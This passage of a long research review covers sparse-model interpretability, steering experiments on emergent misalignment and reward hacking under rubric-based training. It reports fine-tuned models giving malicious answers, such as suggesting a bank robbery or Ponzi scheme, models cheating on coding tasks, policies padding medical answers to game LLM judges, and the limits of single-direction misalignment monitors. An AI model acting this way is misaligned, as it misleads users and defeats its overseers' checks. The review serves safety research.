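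To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect in this way, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens. The strictest test required a rule to do reliably well across ten new samples of text. These are the percentages of sampled non-zero MLP weights that passed:

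| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (from Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (from Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on short stories, because both use the same text. The dense models' scores in the first column show how easily a language model can find a rule that fits by chance.

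Part of the difference may arise because few single weights in the dense models had much effect, and it is hard to describe when a weight matters if it rarely does. Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, such as responding to mentions of a person, because most rules depended only on one token or its neighbours. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

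### Sparse structure in another basis

Weight-sparse models show that a network can do some simple tasks with very few connections. Even an unfaithful circuit shows this for the prompts it handles, because it does the task by itself. The circuits found in ordinary networks are larger, which suggests that these networks do the same tasks less sparsely, at least when we describe them in neurons and residual channels.

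Pruning can only remove the units it starts with, so the size of the circuit it finds depends on the choice of basis. Suppose a neuron reads from just one of 2,048 residual channels. In an ordinary transformer, we could rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust every weight to match without changing any output. The neuron would then read from all 2,048 channels, and pruning would find a much larger circuit. Weight-sparse training rewards axes that line up with the computation, but there is no particular reason for ordinary training to produce them. Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons in a dense model, which also shows how much the basis matters.

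*Sparse Transformer* directly shows that a dense layer can hide a sparse computation from someone who studies only the dense neurons. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, but each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts and expressions of time.

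Recovering the sparse units can be hard even without this mixing. An SAE with the correct width and L0, trained on the sparse layer's output, learned directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 to the true ones. A transcoder, which also uses the layer's input, reached 0.71.

The imitation experiment shows that a dense network can contain hidden sparse structure, but it doesn't show that dense networks usually do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) describes a search for such structure in an ordinary one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Researchers at Anthropic replaced its neurons with transcoder features and listed every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all. Many of these connections exist only because so many features share a narrow residual stream.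 For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows it in the training data.

Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, so the description is long even though it is sparse relative to the number of possible connections. The researchers suspect that a better basis would be sparser.

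### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues' "bridges" are a possible way to find such a basis. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and place a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. It works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels. Besides predicting text, the combined system has to meet three requirements:

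- The bridges must accurately predict each model's activations from the other's.
- A run that starts in the dense model and switches to the sparse one must give the dense model's predictions.
- A run that starts in the sparse model and switches to the dense one must also give the dense model's predictions.

A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to combine layers from the two models. Training covers only the combinations that switch between the models once.

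The sparse model explains the dense one only if their intermediate steps correspond as well as their predictions, so that changing a value in the sparse model has the same effect as the matching change in the dense one. The bridges must also preserve everything the dense model uses, including on rare inputs, because whatever they lose will be missing from the explanation. The bridges compare the models only between layers, so the two models could still reach the same result in different ways within a layer.

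Gao and colleagues tested on two tasks whether changes in the sparse model would affect the dense model. In the first, they edited a sparse-model channel that records the type of quotation mark, switching its value from double to single, and passed the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that predicts a colon at the end of a line also worked, but had a weaker effect. These tests show that the dense model uses information that the bridge can locate. They don't show that it computes the information with the same small circuit, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

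One proposal for saving computation is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as ones that involve deception. Developers would then need examples of the deception they want to detect.

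## Steering experiments: how much a single direction controls

Steering experiments directly change a single direction in a dense model's activations, whereas bridges let researchers change one channel of a sparse model and see how a dense model responds. The most discussed steering results concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful examples from one narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

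Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on bad advice has the same effect. After being trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

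Jacob Dunefsky explains in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* that if all misaligned behaviour shared one representation, developers could suppress all of it by intervening in one place. If insecure code, hostility to humans and power-seeking each had their own representation, developers would have to deal with them separately and could never be sure they had found them all.

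### Adding and removing a direction

To find a candidate direction, researchers collect aligned and misaligned answers, average the model's activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. They steer the model by adding a multiple of the resulting vector to its activations. To ablate the direction, they remove the part of each activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

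Here h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). A direction is one-dimensional by definition, but it can be dense, since v may have thousands of non-zero entries.

Soligo and colleagues used this method in 2025 on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counts as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

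One version of the chat model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. Adding its misalignment direction to the original chat model produced misaligned answers up to 50% of the time. In a smaller medical fine-tune with nine adapters, ablating a single direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Ablating the same direction in a model with 336 adapters that had learned to recommend dangerous sports cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%.

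The important result is that the direction also works in a model trained on different data, which the method does not guarantee. Finding a single direction is not itself evidence of a single cause, because subtracting two averages always gives exactly one direction, however many causes the behaviour has.

Other parts of the network also show signs of convergence. Arturi and colleagues report in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* that training on different narrow tasks changes a model's weights in similar, low-dimensional ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads that contribute most to the misalignment direction in three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Three heads were in the top five for every version,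 whereas lists of five drawn at random from the 368 candidates would almost never share even one.

Restoring each version's top five heads to their original behaviour reduced misalignment from 39% to 23% for medicine, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. So a few heads have a large effect, but a good deal of misalignment remains after restoring them. The test used only nine prompts, and all three training sets consisted of advice.

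### Different directions with similar effects

Soligo and colleagues also trained a minimal version of the model with a single rank-1 adapter, which can only add multiples of one vector to the activations. The vector it learned caused emergent misalignment, but its cosine similarity to the main direction was 0.04. Two random directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so the learned vector was nearly unrelated to the main direction.

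They suggest two explanations. First, the vectors may share a small relevant component buried in noise. Removing the main direction from the adapter's vector lowered misalignment by 30%, even though a similarity of 0.04 means the removed part made up only about 0.16% of the vector's squared length. Second, the vectors may point in different directions but have similar effects on later layers, where the changes they caused had a similarity of 0.42.

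Dunefsky found something similar with even less data. He optimised four vectors, each to make a Qwen coding model write one particular piece of malicious code. When combined with a vector that suppressed refusals, all four also made the model's answers to unrelated questions more harmful. Their cosine similarities to one another ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. We would expect this if roughly a quarter of each vector's squared length lay along a common direction and the rest were unrelated. At high strengths, the model talked about hacking instead of showing general misalignment, so the vectors also carried information about the original task.

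*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to a universal direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, another open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Format accounts for part of the difference. In a Qwen model, rewriting the same medical advice as computer code lowered the similarity to 0.46.

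They then ablated the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, and misalignment rose:

| Model and training data | Direction removed | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, medical advice | Its own | 11.25% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, extreme sports | From medical advice | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, medical advice | Its own | 4.48% | 1.30% |
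| Olmo-3.1-32B, medical advice | From insecure code | 4.48% | 15.28% |

The last row is a single case, and Li and colleagues don't explain why misalignment rose instead of staying the same. The removed direction may have carried something that suppressed misalignment. The successful transfers were between models trained on similar-looking advice, so they are weak evidence that one direction controls harmful behaviour in general.

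### Misaligned personas and a suppressed assistant

Wang and colleagues looked for causes with an SAE of 2.1 million latents instead of a difference of averages. They ranked the latents by how much more active each became after training on bad advice, steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, and then studied the ten with the strongest effects.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to jailbreak a model by giving it a new identity. Several others involve sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Steering with any of the ten could make GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from their original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it, including their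 other behaviors.

The ten latents are correlated but have different effects. The toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations without reducing the factual accuracy of answers, while a sarcasm latent did reduce it. The researchers stopped at ten, so the number doesn't show that misalignment has ten causes.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. About a fifth of the latents they selected as plausible causes produced misalignment. One latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest latents produced different kinds of bad answer to the same prompt: fantasies of being worshipped, strict rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. How strongly a latent caused misalignment didn't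 predict how well it could repair it. The strongest latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign models across all the training subjects.

"Persona" may not be the right description. Li and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code behaved worse on prompts that resembled their training data, while four models told to act evil showed no such pattern on average. But Olmo showed nearly the same pattern in both conditions, and Gemma showed the opposite pattern when told to be evil. Costa and Vicente's *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also reports that insecure-code models answer differently from ordinary models playing toxic characters.

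All of these searches started with activity that increases after harmful training. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* instead examined the latents whose activity fell the most. Many of them concern explanations, advice and answers to questions. The latent with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

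However, suppressing these latents in the original model often had little effect. OpenAI therefore distinguishes persona latents, which drive misalignment, from assistant latents, which protect against it. Testing only whether a latent can make an aligned model misbehave would miss many of the protective ones.

### Why training finds the general solution

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026), Soligo and colleagues studied why a model trained only on bad medical advice becomes misaligned more broadly. They found that a direction for giving bad medical advice alone also exists, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient.

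An earlier update on the work, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, describes the training that produced the narrow solution. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a model that was misaligned on about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the misalignment to medicine, because the model learned either both kinds of misalignment or hardly any. Training succeeded when it penalised any change in the model's predictions on non-medical questions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

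The researchers then compared the two solutions. The general one fitted the medical training data better and required smaller changes to the model. Its performance also declined more slowly when they added random noise to the trained weights. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, the model became generally misaligned.

In the discussion below the update, one of the researchers suggested why a model that is bad at everything might fit medical data better than one trained to be bad only at medicine. The narrow model must distinguish medical questions from others, and confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. A narrow model might give it 0.9 on 95% of questions but only 0.01 on the 5% it misclassifies as non-medical. Its average probability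 would be higher, at about 0.86, but so would its loss, at 0.33. A commenter doubted that models would misclassify medical questions so badly, and the researchers presented the idea as a hypothesis.

Limited capacity may also matter. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* describes experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI in which misalignment peaked when the adapters had a rank of about 50 and fell at higher ranks. This fits the idea that a model with more room to change can learn the narrow solution.

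Making a network bad in general therefore takes a smaller change than making it bad only about medicine, provided the network already has a concept of badness. The result doesn't show how much information that concept contains.

### Does one direction make morality simple?

A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* drew a much stronger conclusion from emergent misalignment. The commenter argued that if one or a few directions control whether a model is "generally evil", then a very small subspace underlies the model's understanding of morality, and presumably the structure of morality in its training text. The commenter also hoped for "emergent alignment", in which training a model to be good in some respects would make it good in many others.

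The opposing view, the elephant argument, is that a direction for goodness works only because the rest of the network already represents the concept of goodness. On this view, the direction points to the concept but does not contain it.

Steering experiments can't show how complicated a concept is. Suppose a network checks every action against 1,000 unrelated moral rules and writes "bad" along a single direction if the action breaks any of them. Adding or removing that direction would control the network's behaviour completely. The experiment would give the same result if the network had only one rule.

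The first commenter largely accepted the objection and made the more careful claim that if we could list possible actions and how good people think they are, fewer than ten factors would probably explain most of the variation, and the direction found in steering experiments might be the first of them. This claim is about the number of factors, so it could be true even if each one takes a great many bits to describe.

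The best evidence on this comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in each of the 104 resulting models. The usual single misalignment rate tracked the average amount of misbehaviour well, but it left 40.5% of the variation in the eight scores unexplained. It accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% in deception. This suggests one large general factor and at least one other. The study can't test the claim about ten factors, because eight scores can't vary in more than eight dimensions.

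A model with a single direction for misbehaviour might still need many for moral judgement. The usual test separates ordinary answers from admiration for dictators and advice to commit crimes. It doesn't cover questions on which decent people disagree, such as whether to break a promise to help a stranger or how to weigh privacy against safety. A direction that detects misbehaviour could be useless for those questions.

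The pointer is still useful. Dunefsky found each of his vectors from a single example, so locating a concept in a trained model can take far less data than teaching it from scratch. The sample-size calculation in the original post doesn't account for this prior knowledge. But the pointer leads to the model's idea of good conduct, including any errors in it.

### How large is the concept in the weights?

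The first commenter suggested measuring what fraction of a model's weights relate to a concept. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 gigabytes. Those 8 gigabytes must hold everything the model has learned, including what it has learned about goodness.

This limit is loose. A direction of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 10 kilobytes, which is enough to identify the concept to someone who already has the network. Describing the full concept could take up to 8 gigabytes. Even if moral judgement used only a thousandth of the weights, describing it would take 8 megabytes, about as much text as a dozen novels.

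To measure what steering leaves out, researchers could look for the smallest set of weights that preserves a model's moral judgements on new cases, and compare it with the set needed for an unrelated concept such as "elephant". The comparison matters because many of the weights wouldn't be specific to morality. For example, a model can't recognise theft without understanding ownership, and it isn't obvious whether the weights for ownership should count as part of morality.

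The result would be an upper limit on the description length of the model's working concept, since a better encoding might be shorter. Like circuit sizes, it would depend on the cases tested and on how much of the model's judgement had to be preserved. It wouldn't show how many dimensions the concept has, because even a single dimension can take a long description to specify.

### What a one-direction monitor misses

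Suppose a developer monitors Olmo with the direction from medical advice, and further training shifts the model's activations by 10 units along another misalignment direction. The monitor registers a shift of about 7.7 if the training data are bad financial advice, but −0.4 if they are insecure code, which makes the model appear slightly safer than before. Removing the monitored direction could leave the new misalignment in place or, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, make things worse.

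Deception may be particularly easy to miss. Domingues and colleagues found that it was the largest change for nine of their 13 datasets, but the general misalignment rate tracked it poorly. A direction chosen because it predicts that rate could easily track deception poorly too, although they didn't test any directions.

Monitoring a direction can still catch problems that tests of behaviour miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became more active with only 5% bad training data, before their test detected any misaligned answers. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but gave no misaligned answers on the same test. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, some models trained with a weak penalty gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the changes to their weights. This suggests that the general direction was present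 but too weak to produce misaligned answers.

Evidence of repair needs similar caution. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code with 35 steps of training on good data, but some behaviours on a broader test still hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an apparently instant repair that was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

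Monitoring many directions would cover more causes, including protective latents that become less active. But *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment* points out that an SAE can reveal only the features it has learned. Developers also have to work out which changes matter. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents without using any test for misalignment, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that had increased most. They did not establish whether they could have identified those four as the dangerous ones without already knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

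## Training on short lists of criteria

A reward based on a few criteria can make a model worse even if every criterion is good, because training also changes properties that the criteria leave out. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, developers train the model on plainly bad examples.

### Early experiments with incomplete rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards, mostly using progressively larger networks, and tracked a separate true reward.

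In the COVID task, the true reward covered public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy ignored political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions before signs of infection were visible. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but a real government might have faced unrest. In a traffic task, the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones kept it on the ramp because more cars were already on the highway and would have had to slow down.

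The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size. Four of the proxies measured the right things with the wrong weights, and one of these caused a fall. The other five measured different things or covered a narrower range, and four of these caused a fall. In these cases the choice of what to measure mattered more than the weights, but nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a general rule. Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, so a positive correlation didn't make a proxy safe to optimise.

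### How a checklist becomes a reward

Rubrics for language models usually apply to a single prompt. A second language model, the judge, checks whether a response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted sum described earlier, divided by the total weight so that meeting every criterion scores 1. The usual training method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

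Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 4 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 2 points each for eight easier things, such as naming possible causes or suggesting a follow-up appointment. A long response that does all eight but never mentions an ambulance scores 16/20, or 0.8. A short response that says to call an ambulance and names a likely cause scores 6/20, or 0.3. If the model samples both, training makes the long, dangerous one more likely.

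Real rubrics can create the same incentive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how the reward changed after small edits to an untrained model's answers on 300 clinical cases. Naming one more item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### A list of one criterion

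The shortest possible list has one criterion, that the final answer is correct. Developers often use such outcome rewards for mathematics and coding because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, they take few resources to compute when a program can check the answer. The reward gives no weight to how the model reached the answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as careful analysis, as *AudioRSI* (2026) points out. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the right option in a question about magnets after misreading two repelling poles as attracting, and an outcome reward would reinforce that reasoning.

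How much this matters depends on how easily a model can be right for the wrong reasons. A guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question, but only one time in a thousand when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers to a set of mathematics problems very rarely came with invalid reasoning, but that when models had to say which of two responses was better, they often chose correctly and gave flawed reasons. A single criterion can therefore be enough if it is hard to meet without meeting the ones left out.

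Scoring the reasoning directly also has problems. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) tested two reward models built to score individual steps and found that their scores still tracked the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small Qwen model rewarded only for its steps often contradicted itself.

### What rubric training did to medical answers

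The most detailed study of rubric rewards is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026). Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. The researchers trained on each subject twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in training, checked the results. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the stronger judge agreed on 92% of both.

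The measure of judging errors was the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Some of these remaining disagreements may be the panel's mistakes, because GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts' verdicts about as well as the panel's members did. The share also rose in medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models and the weak judge.

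A better judge didn't solve the problem. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric in front of them, the panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

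| Quality | Original model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes would lead us to expect this kind of loss.

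The overall verdict depends on what the judges value. Mahmoud and colleagues told the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reused these instructions with GPT-5.4 as the judge. One of the paper's trained models beat its untrained version in 21% of comparisons under these instructions, but in 89% under instructions from another paper. The paper didn't report a result under the second set for a model trained on an ordinary rubric reward, so we don't know whether that model would still have lost.

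### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, by whether they require something to be present in the answer or absent from it. For example, a presence criterion might be that the answer states a particular fact about pregnancy, and an absence criterion might be that it doesn't invent eligibility rules. The researchers counted checks for false statements as absence criteria.

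| Criteria | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Specific facts | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other prohibitions | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Their explanation is that a rubric writer can list the facts and warnings a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. The model therefore gains by adding relevant-sounding material and loses little if it is wrong. Safety disclaimers improved the most, and a model can add those to almost any medical answer regardless of the patient.

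The evidence for this is correlational. As the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers grew longer and contained more false claims, but the share of false claims didn't change. Scores on the absence criteria also barely reflected the damage. Satisfaction of the "no errors" criteria even rose slightly, while the panel's rating of factual correctness fell by 0.85.

Mahmoud and colleagues found smaller declines on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. They tested the same model, which had trained on the RubricHub rubrics, so the result doesn't show that balanced rubrics are safer to train on.

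A rubric can also cover countless errors with one broad criterion. Ryu and colleagues added two such criteria to every medical rubric, one requiring all claims to be correct and one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary. The trained model's win rate against the untrained one rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Giving the existing absence criteria more weight raised it to 8.5%. So a shortage of absence criteria is probably not the whole explanation, and how the reward combines the criteria may matter too.

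### Omitted criteria and mistaken judges

Reward can rise while the model gets worse, either because the list omits something important or because the judge credits a response for an item it doesn't satisfy. In the chest-pain example, the rubric might omit a penalty for burying the advice to call an ambulance under pages of other advice. The judge would make an error if a response contained only "seek help if symptoms persist" and it counted this as telling the person to call an ambulance. A better judge would fix this error, but the penalty would still be missing from the rubric.

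Researchers can separate judging errors from omissions in the rubric by changing one thing at a time. They can find judging errors by having a better judge regrade the same response on the same rubric. They can find omissions by comparing the same judges' opinions with and without the rubric, provided that the judges notice what is missing. Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons.

Later studies mostly concentrate on judging errors. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, graded the same responses with GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Measured against Sonnet's grades, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about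 40% of all the criteria late in the training of an 8-billion-parameter medical model.

Ryu and colleagues measured the rubric's omissions by looking for false or unnecessary content that it didn't penalise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports scores on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. These scores can reveal both missing criteria and criteria with too little weight.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that training can also make a model worse on criteria that are on the list. They sorted chat criteria into five groups, including factual reliability and communication style. The total reward rose throughout training, but scores on the listed conciseness criteria fell steadily because other criteria carried much more weight.

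### Remedies from August to October 2026

Five of these papers propose remedies, which they tested on different models and benchmarks:

| Remedy | Model and measure | Ordinary rubric reward | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropping (Yang and colleagues, August) | Qwen3-8B, stronger judge's score on science questions | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Grouping (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, September) | Qwen3-4B, physicians' criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
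| Precision (Ryu and colleagues, October) | Qwen2.5-7B, medical win rate against the untrained model | 3.1% | 68.0% |
| Revision (Fan and Yoon, October) | Qwen3-4B, accuracy on hard medical conversations | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| Balancing (Xia and colleagues, October) | Qwen3-4B, win rate on chat prompts | 67.4 | 72.5 |

The size of the gains can't be compared between rows. Even on the same chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, the untrained Qwen3-4B scores 61.8 in Xia and colleagues' set-up and 12.9 in the set-up used in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

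**Criteria that must all hold.** The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the ambulance criterion shares a group with three of the easy ones, a response that misses it loses 10 of the 20 points instead of 4. The long response's score then drops from 0.8 to 0.5, since it can still earn points from the other groups.

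The paper argues against Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave too much out. Ordinary rubric training reduced the score on physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them raised it to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. This is good evidence that adding up separate criteria causes part of the damage in medicine. But even the full method reached only 36.8, far below the untrained model, so omissions could explain much of the rest. In science, grouping alone recovered at most 3.2 points and the full method 7.5.

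The two explanations also imply different outcomes for stronger models. Models should make up for missed criteria with easy points less often as they improve, because a model that can meet every criterion doesn't need to. But a criterion missing from the list is still missing when a model earns the maximum reward, and a stronger model may exploit that omission more thoroughly.

**Dropping criteria at random.** Yang and colleagues remove a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step and score all responses to a prompt on the rest. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" then no longer raises the score at every step. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8, so most of the benefit came from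 slowing the decline.

Randomly dropping criteria can't make up for ones missing from the list, which still have a weight of zero. Over many steps, each listed criterion keeps roughly its original share of the reward. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion could keep rewarding the same trick.

**Adding a precision objective.** Ryu and colleagues treat the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that the response covers. They add precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. The basic version of their reward is

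F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A response with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.25 scores 0.38, so padding lowers the score substantially even if it meets another criterion or two. Average length fell from 9,195 characters under the ordinary reward to 3,533 under this one, while recall fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. A model trained with slightly more weight on recall also met more absence criteria than the untrained model (42.9% against 40.4%).

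However, the method decides whether a sentence is necessary by matching it to the rubric. A true and useful warning that isn't on the rubric would earn no credit and would probably lower precision, so it could have negative weight, whereas an ordinary rubric would give it zero weight. The method therefore protects against unlisted faults but risks discouraging useful content that the rubric leaves out.

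**Revising the rubric during training.** In Fan and Yoon's method, a response earns credit on a criterion only to the extent that it contains the required content and supports it. After each stage of training, the method moves weight towards the kinds of criteria the model often fails and rewrites unclear criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision has to preserve the original requirement, so these revisions mostly address judging errors and can't add a requirement missing from the original rubric.

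It isn't clear that the better wording causes the improvement. A new model trained on the finished rubric scored 9.0, lower than the 10.6 from ordinary training on the original rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of changes matters, but they ran each configuration only once. Yang and colleagues tested an existing method that shifts weight towards the criteria on which responses differ most, and it did worse than no remedy. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

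**Balancing the groups.** Xia and colleagues standardise the scores within each of their five groups and then average the groups equally, so a group with many criteria doesn't dominate. Balancing did better than random dropping on chat prompts (72.5 against 69.5 for the better dropping rate) and about equally well on medical ones, where the rubrics were already more balanced.

They also tried to fill in missing criteria with a reward model trained on comparisons between whole responses. They subtracted the part of its score that the rubric groups could predict and used the remainder as an extra group, which raised the chat result to 79.6. But the reward model alone reached 77.1, almost ten points more than the ordinary rubric reward. Arena-Hard may favour the reward model because both judge whole responses, but the gap still suggests that the rubrics missed much of what makes one chat response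 better than another. The reward model's single score doesn't show what they missed, though an interpretable reward model might.

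## Preference data: how many factors explain people's choices

Rubric writers decide in advance which properties of a response matter. Researchers can instead start with records of which responses people chose and find the properties that predict those choices. If a handful of properties predict them well, a reward based on those few properties may be enough. But the number of properties they find depends on the responses people had to choose between, as well as on what people care about.

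### From pairs of responses to 32 features

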